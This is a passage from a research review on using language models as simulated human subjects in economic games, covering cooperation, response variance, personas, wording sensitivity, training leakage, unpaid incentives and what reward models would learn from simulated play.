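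The two accounts are easier to tell apart in the last round of a game with a known end. Defection can no longer be punished, so a textbook player defects, while a player who believes that people ought to repay cooperation still cooperates with a partner who has cooperated. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed, going from 56% to 57%. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have made cooperation a goal in itself for Claude, but acknowledges that the model may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. Claude Haiku 4.5 defected in Kundu and colleagues' one-shot game, which is a reason to doubt that the whole Claude family values cooperation for its own sake, although Haiku is a smaller model.

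People cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates more often than that and Gemini 3 Pro never does. Correcting for "overly cooperative AI" would bring Claude Opus 4.6 closer to the human rate but could not do the same for Gemini 3 Pro.

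## Why do simulated subjects vary too little, and can personas fix it?

Many models give nearly the same answer every time they play. Researchers have tried to add variety by raising the temperature and by writing personas. These methods act on different sources of variation.

### Variation within and between subjects

Suppose that many people play the dictator game several times each. The law of total variance splits the variance of all their gifts (the average squared distance from the mean) into two parts:

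total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people's averages

In a hypothetical population, half the people are selfish and half are fair. A selfish person gives 0 or 10 tokens out of 100, equally often, and a fair person gives 40 or 50, also equally often. Each gift is 5 tokens from that person's average, so the within-person variance is 25. The two types average 5 and 45 tokens, each 20 from the overall mean of 25, so the between-person variance is 400. Differences between people therefore account for 94% of the total variance of 425.

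Suppose a model with a fixed prompt gives 50 tokens 96% of the time, and 0, 10, 40 and 90 tokens 1% of the time each. Its answers have a variance of about 58, however often a researcher samples it. All of this variation is within one subject, because every call uses the same model and prompt.

Raising the temperature from 1 to T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 2, the model gives 50 tokens 71% of the time and each of the other amounts about 7% of the time, which raises the variance to 402, close to the population's. But a gift of 90, which nobody in the population makes, is as common as a gift of 0, and only about 14% of the model's answers are selfish, compared with half of the human answers. A person who gives 0 once will also give little the next time, while the model will most likely give 50 even if its last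 answer was 0.

| Source of the gifts | Variance within a subject | Variance between subjects | Total | Wasserstein distance from the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and fair people | 25 | 400 | 425 | 0 |
| One model, temperature 1 | 58 | 0 | 58 | 24 |
| One model, temperature 2 | 402 | 0 | 402 | 21 |
| Two personas, one always giving 0 and one always giving 50 | 0 | 625 | 625 | 5 |

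The two personas in the last row produce the variation that temperature can't. Their gifts vary more than the population's, but they are still by far the closest match.

This comparison treats a model as a single person. The 2025 paper *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes an alternative, in which each answer is a random draw from the whole human population. If the model's probabilities matched human frequencies, its answers could reproduce the spread of gifts in a single round. But each new call would be a separate draw. Unless the prompt included the first choice, a simulated player who kept everything as dictator might then return half the money as trustee.

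### Temperature in practice

Temperature adds little variation when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. In a language experiment, *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that a model sampled at temperature 1.0 gave the highest possible rating in every trial of some conditions, while people's ratings in those conditions varied.

Results from economic games are similar. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models play the ultimatum game at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Changing the temperature had a negligible effect on the models' choices. Each decision had only two options, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is how often the model picks the first one, and the variance can't change unless p does. In Teo's public-goods game, a higher temperature did spread out first-round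 contributions, but mostly around one typical amount.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed nine papers that measured variance in simulations of social behaviour. Two found variance comparable to that of people. Variance was lower than in people at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and with several kinds of persona. The models and kinds of persona used in the two papers with comparable variance produced too little variance in other studies.

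However, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that higher temperatures widened the range of answers and brought their distribution closer to the human one in simulated experiments on operations management, the study of business decisions such as how much stock to order. In the table above, the distance from the human distribution also falls, from 24 to 21, although the model still contains no selfish or fair types. A higher temperature may help a researcher who needs only a rough spread of one-shot answers, but it won't produce players who stay selfish or fair from one game to the next.

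*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrow range to alignment. The researchers argue that a base model learns to continue text in many people's voices, and that alignment then trains it to use one voice, that of a helpful assistant. Aligned models were also worse at predicting comments people wrote on Reddit. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was typically 50 to 100% higher than that of the matching base models.

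Moon and colleagues add that alignment mostly removes unfavourable traits, which in these games would mean losing the selfish and vindictive players. That fits the generous dictators and forgiving responders among aligned models, but the evidence comes from Reddit comments, which can't show how a model divides money. Alignment is unlikely to be the only cause, since Teo's pooled settings were also far from the human distribution, and half of them used base models.

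### Roles and traits that researchers write

The simplest personas use no human data. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) tested three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023 with altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish roles, such as "a selfless philanthropist" and "a cunning strategist". A control group had no such role. On a scale from 0 to 1, dictators in the control group gave 0.18 on average. Altruistic dictators gave 0.44, cooperative ones 0.38, selfish ones 0.05 and competitive ones 0.03, so the roles produced both generous and selfish players.

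By the law of total variance, the published means and standard deviations imply that differences between the five groups, weighted equally, account for about 35% of the variance in dictator gifts but only about 10% in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Much of the rest came from variations in the instructions, the version of the model and, in the repeated game, the partner's strategy. Phelps and Russell varied details such as capital letters and the labels on the options to stand in for individual differences like age or IQ. These variations do add variance, but a preference that changes with capital letters has no human counterpart.

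The roles also worked less well in the repeated game. Selfish players still cooperated 41% of the time, more than competitive ones. Cooperative players treated a partner who always defected much like one who defected first and then copied their moves. Phelps and Russell didn't compare the roles with human players. A researcher who uses such roles still has to decide how many philanthropists and strategists to include, and Horton and colleagues had to fit those proportions to human choices.

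Ferraz and colleagues based their personas on the Dark Factor of Personality, a scale psychologists use to measure people's general tendency to pursue their own interests at others' expense. They wrote a description for each of five levels, and the highest begins "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests". Proposers had €40 and chose between splitting it equally and keeping €32. Responders accepted or refused an offer of €8. The human baseline came from 4,166 people who had played the same game and filled in the scale.

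Proposers responded strongly to the descriptions. Equal offers fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest, compared with a fall from 90% to 34% among people. Many models were always fair at low levels and always selfish at high ones, like the two exaggerated personas in the table. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which Ferraz and colleagues tested on a smaller scale, showed this pattern even more clearly. Averaged over all five levels, the models offered an equal split 49% of the time and people 81%. Part of that gap arises because the simulation had equal numbers at each level, whereas few people score near the top. The main results compare the levels with one another and with people, so they don't show how much the descriptions improve on a model given no description.

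Simulated responders changed much less. Their acceptance rate was 69% at the lowest level of the trait, 92% in the middle and 75% at the highest, and five models accepted every offer at every level. Among people, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest, according to the paper's results. But its introduction reports greater acceptance among people with high scores, so the direction needs checking. Either way, the trait affected acceptance much more in people than in the models. It explained 37% of the variance in simulated offers but only 4% in simulated responses, where the choice of model explained 42%.

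The models' explanations changed even when their choices didn't. The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of explanations at the lowest level and 9% at the highest. A researcher who read the explanations to check whether a persona had worked would therefore wrongly conclude that it had changed the responders' choices.

Ferraz and colleagues also tried a stronger prompt that spelled out what each level implied for the payoffs. In the five models they tested, more selfish responders now accepted more often, but every model's acceptance rates moved further from human rates. If the results section is correct about the human pattern, the gap may have grown because the prompt describes a selfish person as someone who takes any money on offer, while real people with high scores would rather punish the proposer.

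### Traits and interviews from real people

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave personas measured traits instead of invented ones. They built 1,000 personas from a paid survey of 1,000 Americans that measured 21 economic traits, including altruism, trust, patience and dislike of having less than others. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro played the ultimatum game with no persona, with six of the traits, or with all 21.

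Personas helped simulated responders more than proposers. With the better of the two sets of traits, the Wasserstein distance from human responses fell by 58 to 69% for responders, depending on the model. All three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins out of 100 without personas, but with them, acceptance rose gradually with the offer, as it does among people. For proposers, the distance fell by only 14 to 33%, and Gemini just moved from offering 40 almost every time to offering mostly 50. More traits didn't always help, since Gemini rejected too many offers when given all 21.

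Kitadai and colleagues suggest that responders are easier to simulate because traits such as a dislike of having less than others directly affect whether they accept an offer, whereas a proposer also has to predict the other player's reaction. The comparison favours the personas because, at a temperature of zero, a model without a persona has almost no way to vary its offers. A thousand different prompts of any kind might have spread them out. A control with invented trait values would show how much the real measurements contribute. Because the traits and the human game choices came from different people, the study can't show whether any persona plays like the person it is based on.

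Much richer information about each person doesn't necessarily help in games. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) extended their interview study and reran it with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 Americans, who had also played dictator, trust, public-goods and prisoner's dilemma games for real money. Compared with prompts with only demographic details, this information closed 57% of the overall gap in variance between simulated and real people.

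In the games, however, interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of individual choices. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic details. The model also stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money, and training an open-weight model on other participants' answers didn't fix this. When people played the same games again two weeks later, their choices differed by 0.21 on average. A good part of the variation in human play therefore comes from the same person choosing differently at different times, and no description of a person could predict all of it.

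### Profiles from earlier games

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from what people had done in earlier games instead of asking them about themselves. They started with 366 public-goods games, each with different rules, and had GPT-5 mini write a profile of each of the 3,691 participants. Each profile scores the player from 0 to 10 on up to 30 features, with evidence from the player's choices and messages.

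Na and colleagues compared a second set of simulations with human games from the same 366. The feature that helped most was withdrawal after adverse peer behaviour, meaning how sharply a player cuts contributions after others free-ride or cause conflict. They then gave simulated players profiles with only this feature and compared their games with 250 human games, played by new participants under 40 new sets of rules. The profiles came from a random sample of real players, so the researchers did not have to guess how many players of each type to include.

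The outcome was group efficiency, which is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything (rewards and punishments can push it outside that range). The researchers measured the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and human efficiency. It was 0.149 with the profiles, compared with 0.258 for simply assuming an efficiency of 0.5 and 0.091 between two human samples. The profiles therefore closed

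(0.258 − 0.149) / (0.258 − 0.091) ≈ 65%

of the gap between an uninformed guess and a second human sample. The 95% interval runs from 38 to 68%. On the same scale, GPT-5 mini without a profile scored −1, no better than the guess. Three general-purpose persona collections scored 19, −2 and −9, and a short text with age, sex, education and occupation gave no clear improvement over no profile.

The distance was about 43% smaller than with no profile. Kitadai and colleagues' personas produced a larger drop for ultimatum responders, but Na and colleagues' gain is more convincing because they tested their profiles on new people and new rules. Adding features didn't help, since complete profiles scored 62.5. When Na and colleagues changed the models, the gain remained, but different features were most useful. Each feature came with examples of the player's past contributions, so those examples may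 matter more than the trait's name.

The score measures groups, so it doesn't show whether individual players respond to one another as people do. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a realistic overall curve with very unrealistic individual reactions. An improvement in efficiency could come from a better average as well as from more realistic variety.

The same study also tested a second type of game, in which two players each request an amount of money. In the basic version, a player earns a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the other. When the researchers pooled games with similar bonus rules, profiles raised the match with human requests from 12 to 73.5. But within individual sets of payoffs, profiles raised the average error from 0.27 to 0.32. The simulated players made the right mix of requests overall but matched them to the wrong payoffs. Profiles from one type of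 game could also worsen simulations of another.

### Caricature of groups

Personas often name a group, such as a political party, an ethnicity or a gender. A model may then answer as outsiders imagine its members would, perhaps because much of the text that names a group describes it from outside. Such a caricature can exaggerate the variance between groups and reduce the variance within each group.

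The evidence comes mostly from surveys and from descriptions of people that models write. Na and colleagues cite studies of both that found stereotypes and distorted group differences, but didn't test for these in their own games. In Park and colleagues' survey data, demographic prompts tied people's attitudes too closely to their political ideology, and using interviews and surveys closed 60% of that gap. Demographic prompts correctly predicted 60.4% of individual answers, barely more than the 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer.

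An early warning in economic games was the large gap between men and women among Aher and colleagues' simulated responders. Moon and colleagues ran a more direct test, simulating American Democrats and Republicans in dictator and trust games and comparing how much each favoured their own party. Short prompts listed demographic details, including party. Longer prompts contained a life story that a base model had written by answering interview questions, and the researchers matched each story to a real participant with similar demographics.

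The table shows how much more money players gave to members of their own party than to members of the other party. The simulated figures are averages of the published results for three models, and those for short prompts are also averaged over three wordings.

| Game and year of the human study | Party of the player | People | Short prompts | Life stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, 2015 | Democrat | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
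| Dictator, 2015 | Republican | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Dictator, 2021 | Democrat | 2.46 | 1.99 | 2.60 |
| Dictator, 2021 | Republican | 2.33 | 1.57 | 2.13 |
| Trust, 2018 | Democrat | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Trust, 2018 | Republican | 1.22 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| Trust, 2021 | Democrat | 2.11 | 1.74 | 1.93 |
| Trust, 2021 | Republican | 1.76 | 0.90 | 1.56 |

Short prompts understated partisanship in 59 of the 72 individual comparisons, so this test doesn't support the idea that models always exaggerate group differences. Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side equally in the 2015 study, but every combination of model and short prompt made Democrats more partisan than Republicans. Life stories brought the averages closer to the human ones in seven of the eight rows. Moon and colleagues compare only these average gaps, so their results don't show whether simulated Republicans differ from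 one another as much as real ones do.

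## Do the results survive new wording and unfamiliar games?

Most of the games in these studies are famous. Textbooks explain the ultimatum game, for example, and many papers repeat its instructions and results. A model that offers 40% of the money may be predicting how people bargain, or it may be reproducing training text about this particular game. Researchers call it training leakage when that text includes the tested experiment or its results.

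### Recall, and how to test for it

Leakage becomes a problem when a researcher uses a model for games it wasn't tested on. Suppose a model has memorised the results of six of ten test games. It matches people in all six, but in only one of the other four. Its score is 70%, yet a researcher who uses it for an unpublished game should expect a match only about 25% of the time.

Models don't always reproduce results that leaked into their training data. Horton and colleagues' models, for example, failed to reproduce Charness and Rabin's published results. Leakage is therefore mainly a reason to distrust close matches between model and human play.

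One way to test whether a model is recalling published results is to change the payoffs or rules until those results no longer apply, and then collect new human choices. Another is to use experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training text ended. A researcher can also choose a model with public training text and search that text for the experiment. But as Hullman and colleagues point out, the largest proprietary models have tended to imitate people best, and their developers typically disclose only the date their training text ends.

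Few researchers run any of these tests. Anthis and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, reviewed 53 studies that compared language models with human subjects. Only one of the 53 compared a model's predictions on novel scenarios with people's, and it used survey experiments, not economic games. Na and colleagues are a more recent exception, because they tested their player profiles on new players and new rules.

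### The same game in different words

Researchers can reword a familiar game and check whether a model's choices stay the same without collecting new human data. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game's instructions and gave each one ten times to eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They then varied the amount, the unit (from dollars to kilograms of rice) or the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The system prompts ranged from empty to long ones written for commercial assistants.

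Most models usually split the money equally, whatever the variation. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which more often kept more than half. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little, but the long prompt written for DeepSeek's assistant made several models give away more. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin".

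Einwiller and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 barely moved from an equal split, though they also list DeepSeek-V3 among the models that the long system prompt made more generous. Stability is weak evidence that a model plays like people, because a model that always gives half passes every test of rewording, while the average person gives about 28%.

A more systematic test comes from Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven decision tasks, changing the story and style but not the choices or payoffs. They then tested how well a model's behaviour under some descriptions predicts its behaviour under another:

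1. Draw random payoffs, such as the size of the pot, and have the language model choose repeatedly under each description.
2. Pool the choices made under several descriptions and fit a linear regression that predicts the choice from the payoffs alone.
3. Use this regression to predict choices under a description left out of the pool.
4. Fit a second regression to data from the left-out description itself, and compare the two sets of predictions.

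If only the payoffs matter to the language model, the two regressions should agree. Dong and colleagues measure their disagreement with the total variation distance. Let f be any rule that scores a pair of predicted and actual choices between 0 and 1. The distance is

TV = the largest possible value of |average f with the first regression − average f with the second|

It is 0 when the two regressions produce the same combinations of predicted and actual choices, and 1 when the combinations don't overlap at all.

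The average over four small and mid-sized models was 0.349. The table shows each task's average and how it changed when the prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

| Task | Average distance | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between lotteries | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Guessing a fraction of the average | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Two-player games with a payoff table | 0.20 | −0.27 |
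| Public goods | 0.46 | −0.07 |
| Ultimatum | 0.48 | +0.09 |
| Dictator | 0.53 | +0.01 |
| Trust | 0.53 | −0.04 |

Choices in the games about fairness and cooperation depend most on wording, and asking for reasoning helps least where fairness is most prominent. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can tie a choice more closely to the payoffs, but can also elaborate on the story in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 had low distances, between 0.05 and 0.13, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on the first three tasks in the table, so their results don't show whether reasoning models are more stable when they have to share money.

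These distances may overstate the problem because the measure describes the worst case. Suppose one regression always predicts a gift of 48 tokens and the other always predicts 52. A rule that scores predictions above 50 as 1 and all others as 0 separates them completely. If the researchers' grouping puts the two predictions in different bins, the distance is 1, even though they differ by only four tokens. A second measure from the same study shows a much smaller effect. Adding the identity of the description to a regression on payoffs increased the explained variance by an average of 7.6 percentage points, or 3.4 points when the model reasoned first. But this average includes the lotteries, where wording hardly mattered.

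People are also sensitive to wording. In the games that Capraro and colleagues collected, people's choices changed a great deal when a single verb was switched from "boost" to "steal". Dong and colleagues didn't give their descriptions to people, so their study can't separate human-like framing effects from arbitrary ones. Gemini's reaction to "BTC" is probably arbitrary, but a story that makes a model more cooperative might also make a person more cooperative.

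### The 11–20 game

A model may still recognise a game after it has been reworded. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Gao, Burtch and colleagues therefore looked for a simple game that models were less likely to have memorised.

They used the 11–20 game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012 and whose variants Na and colleagues later used. Each of two players requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The safest request is 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each request suggests how many steps ahead the player has thought, which economists call the player's level. The game measures expectations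 about other people's reasoning and does not directly measure fairness.

Arad and Rubinstein also tried two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 earns the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays 17 shekels plus any bonus, so asking for even less costs nothing extra. The table shows the students' choices as reported in *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026).

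| Request | Basic (108 people) | Cycle (72 people) | Costless (53 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 16 | 20% | 7% | 16% |
| 17 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 18 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 19 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 20 | 6% | 13% | 15% |

In the basic game, 17 is both the most common request and the best reply to this group. Requesting 17 earns a player 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels on average, while requesting 19 earns 19 + 0.06 × 20 = 20.2.

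Between February and April 2024, Gao and colleagues had eight models play the basic game 1,000 times each. The more advanced ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range and varied more than people's. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one, and larger models weren't reliably closer to it.

People and models also responded differently to the game's variants. In the cycle version, people moved towards 19, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change and GPT-3.5 moved to 12. In the costless version, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed their requests markedly. Gao and colleagues count this as a failure, saying that people's choices didn't change significantly. But in the table, the share of people asking for 19 rose from 12% to 40%, which is very unlikely to be chance in samples of this size. GPT-4 and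 Claude 3 Opus, which again didn't change, therefore look less human here than Gao and colleagues imply.

Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models play more like people. They asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the models to take a deep breath, and stressed the answer's importance, but these prompts had little effect on the largest models. Changing the language of the instructions altered some models' choices. GPT-4's choices, for example, reflected fewer steps of strategic reasoning in Chinese than in English. When GPT-3.5 was told to act as a rational player or as a human, its requests clustered at levels that are rare among people.

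Showing the models examples of human choices helped a little, whether in the prompt, in documents the model could consult, or in further training. Only GPT-4o with further training reproduced the human distribution, and Gao and colleagues think it had learned to copy Arad and Rubinstein's data and wouldn't match people elsewhere. Binz and colleagues' Centaur also failed to reproduce the distribution, despite its training on psychology experiments.

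They also tested for recall by asking models for the instructions of several games. The models couldn't produce the instructions for the 11–20 game, but they generally gave perfect recitations for classic games that measure the same kind of reasoning. One of these asks players to guess a fraction of the average guess, and other researchers had found that models think at least as many steps ahead in it as people do. A person who thinks three steps ahead in the guessing game would probably do so in the 11–20 game too, but Hullman and colleagues warn researchers against expecting models to generalise as people do.

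The contrast is consistent with models relying on recall in the classic games, but doesn't prove it. The games differ in other ways, such as the safe payoff of 20 shekels, and a model may have been trained on a paper that it can't recite. The tested models are also old. Still, GPT-5 mini matched people poorly in Na and colleagues' versions of this game until the researchers added profiles, so the problem didn't end with the models of 2024.

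### Prompts based on a theory

Manning and Horton's more hopeful argument starts with the 11–20 game. They agree that GPT-4o plays it badly without help, since it asked for 19 in 87% of their runs. They think researchers should build the missing variety from a theory of how people decide, then check that it carries over to other games.

Arad and Rubinstein explained their results as a mixture of people who think zero to three steps ahead and people who choose at random. Manning and Horton turned this theory into ten short prompts, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They ran GPT-4o 100 times with each prompt and computed the mixture of prompts whose choices came closest to the human ones in the basic game. The quoted prompt received about 47% of the weight, one describing someone who varies between zero and five steps received 34%, and most of the rest went to a prompt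 for picking lower numbers at random.

In the basic game, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human choices (lower is closer) fell from 2.7 to 0.3. The mixture had been fitted to that game, so the cycle and costless versions are the better test. Its divergence was 0.28 in the cycle version and 0.15 in the costless version, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 for GPT-4o without a prompt.

For comparison, they fitted mixtures of prompts unrelated to strategy. The best mixture of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar, and it fitted badly even in the basic game. Ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17", one for each number, matched the basic game perfectly but did worse than no prompt in the two variants. So even without leakage, a good match in one game can be no evidence of a good match in another.

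Manning and Horton then invented four related games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. They registered their methods in advance and ran the simulations before 955 people played. The mixture's error was 53 to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without a prompt. In two of the games, the mixture predicted the new players' choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's original human data did, partly because the new players, recruited online, chose differently from the students.

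Finally, they defined a family of 883,320 games by combining different ranges, bonuses and rules. Both players could win the bonus in some games, and only one could in others. They drew 1,500 games at random, and about three people played each. Because the sample was random, the average result applies to the whole family, even if some of the games resemble ones in the training text.

The table shows, as a geometric average, how much more probability the mixture gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did. The mixture and most of the alternatives include a 20% chance of a random choice, so that a single unexpected answer doesn't ruin the score.

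| Alternative | Probability ratio in the mixture's favour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a prompt | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model (a standard theory of players who think different numbers of steps ahead) | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.22 |

The last row shows that, in these unfamiliar games, treating every option as equally likely predicted people's choices better than either theory did. It also beat GPT-4o without a prompt, by a factor of about 1.54 / 1.22 = 1.26. The mixture has only a modest advantage over treating all options as equally likely, but it does contain real information, since its most likely option was the one that 24% of people chose, while a random guess would be right about 9% of the time.

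The method also depends on having the right theory. Arad and Rubinstein had already identified the kinds of players from human data, and GPT-4o applied that description to new rules. Manning and Horton acknowledge that no procedure can guarantee accuracy outside a defined family of games. They report substantial improvements in a similar test with Charness and Rabin's allocation games, which are closer to questions of fairness. However, the earlier mixtures that Horton and colleagues fitted to such games still missed the human shares by a wide margin, so theory-based prompts don't make these games easy.

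### Imaginary money

Manning and Horton paid their human players, whereas GPT-4o played without a monetary incentive. In the four invented games, participants had a 10% chance of receiving their points in dollars. In the larger experiment the chance was 1%, and the winners' bonuses averaged $23, or about 23 cents when averaged over all participants.

Economists pay participants because imagined choices can differ from real ones. Manning and Horton cite a 2023 paper by Gandhi and colleagues, which concluded that hypothetical nudges give misleading estimates of how real behaviour changes. That finding isn't about economic games, but studies of games with larger and smaller sums support the same concern. Engel's meta-analysis found that dictators tend to give a smaller share when more money is at stake, and Andersen and colleagues found the same among villagers playing the ultimatum game. Neither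 result compares real with imaginary money, but both suggest that people's generosity depends partly on what it costs them.

A larger stake only changes a number in the model's prompt. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash became much more generous as the amount rose, the opposite of what people do. The models in Polachek and colleagues' study mostly followed no consistent pattern.

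Simulation is still possible, since a model could learn from text about real transactions how people behave when they have something to lose. A researcher could test this by telling half of the simulated dictators that the money is real and half that it is hypothetical, and comparing them with people who played under the same two conditions. Without the unpaid human group, a generous model would be hard to interpret, because people might also be more generous with hypothetical money.

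## What would a reward model learn from simulated play?

A developer who trains a reward model on choices from economic games has to decide whether its scores should represent what people do, what people value, or what people judge acceptable. These differ widely in the dictator game. More people keep everything than share equally, so a reward model that accurately learned what people do would score keeping everything above sharing equally. It would also favour free-riding in the last round of a public-goods game, since most people contribute little by then.

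Many people who keep the money would probably agree that sharing it is fairer. A model by the economists Krupka and Weber allows for this. As *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains, they give each action a number, N, for how socially appropriate it is. In a simple version, a player picks the action with the highest value of

own payoff + γ × N

where γ is how much the player cares about the norm. The chosen action is what the player does, γ is part of what the player values, and N is what people judge acceptable. Two people can agree on N and still behave differently because one has a higher γ.

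In a test described in the same review, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured how sensitive people are to norms. This sensitivity correlated with cooperation in the public-goods game, giving in the dictator game and rejection thresholds in the ultimatum game, but not significantly with ultimatum offers. Offers also depend on fear of rejection, which may hide the influence of norms.

### What people judge acceptable

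*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* measured N directly. In September 2025, 1,153 people in the UK rated every whole-pound division of £10 in the dictator game, on a four-point scale coded from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate). Raters could earn 50p if their rating of a randomly selected division matched the most common rating, which encouraged them to report a shared norm instead of their personal taste. Half judged a human dictator, and half judged a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. The averages below follow from the published regression.

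| Amount given | Human dictator | Language model acting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Giving nothing is the most common choice even though it has the lowest rating. Krupka and Weber's formula can explain this. With the ratings for human dictators, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.75γ and splitting equally is worth 5 + 0.78γ, so a player splits equally if γ is above about 3.3. No gift between £0 and £5 is the best choice at any value of γ. People who share one norm but care about it to different degrees would therefore form two clusters, much as real dictators do. A reward model trained on the choices would learn both clusters, while one trained on the ratings would learn that the equal split is better.

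The equal split had the highest rating whether the dictator was a person or a language model, but people rated every gift from £0 to £7 significantly lower when it came from the model. They rated a gift of £4 as mildly appropriate from a person and roughly neutral from a model. So a developer who used ratings of human conduct to train an AI system would be slightly too lenient about selfish divisions.

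In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated the rejection of each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. When both players were people, participants on balance rated rejection as appropriate for offers up to $3 and inappropriate for offers of $5 or more. The ratings didn't change significantly when a language model rejected the offer on a person's behalf. The norm therefore allows an AI agent to refuse a stingy offer, but a reward model could not learn this from GPT-4o's willingness to accept $1 out of $100. Participants didn't rate acceptance, however, so the results don't show that accepting $1 is wrong.

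These ratings have limits as training data. Raters were told to give their honest opinions but earned a bonus for guessing the majority's answer, which can differ from their own. The study also covers only two countries and two games, and neither game involves a group.

### From choice shares to rewards

Developers often train reward models on pairs of options, using the Bradley–Terry model to turn choices into scores. If a share p of choices favours option A over option B, the difference between their rewards is

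r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. If 60% of people choose A, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If 99% of simulated subjects choose it, the difference is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. If all of them do, no finite difference fits the data, and the difference the reward model learns depends on how long the developer trains it and how strongly training limits large scores.

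This method treats agreement as strength of preference. Among 100 people, a 60–40 split records real disagreement. A hundred answers from one model record only how consistent that model is, and it could choose A over B 99% of the time even if the difference between them is trivial. The developer can also change the reward difference by changing the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the log-odds halve, so the same model chooses A 91% of the time and the reward difference falls from 4.6 to 2.3. At 0.5, it rises to 9.2.

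Training a language model on these scores can exaggerate them further. The table shows the results of applying Shapira and colleagues' training formula to a base model that chooses A half the time. A lower β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model.

| Share choosing A in the data | Reward difference | Share choosing A after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% |
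| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 99.99% |

Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Xiao and colleagues, who call the tendency to favour the dominant preference "preference collapse". Preserving the original range of preferences would require an extra term in the training objective that rewards varied output.

The size of the reward difference matters when fairness has to be weighed against something else, even if a developer is happy with a model that always picks the fairer option. For example, people may see an equal split as less appropriate when the dictator worked for the money. If equality has an advantage of 0.41, a modest reward for recognising effort can outweigh it. If training on simulated play raises that advantage to 4.6, the reward needed to outweigh it is about 11 times as large.

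### The preferences implied by simulated play

To learn what people value, a developer has to infer their preferences from their choices. The inequity-aversion formula from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) shows which preferences would be consistent with the training data, though a reward model wouldn't normally contain the formula.

In this formula, β measures aversion to being ahead and is unrelated to the β in the training formula. Each pound given away narrows the dictator's lead by two pounds, so an equal split implies that β is at least 0.5 but doesn't show how far above 0.5 it is.

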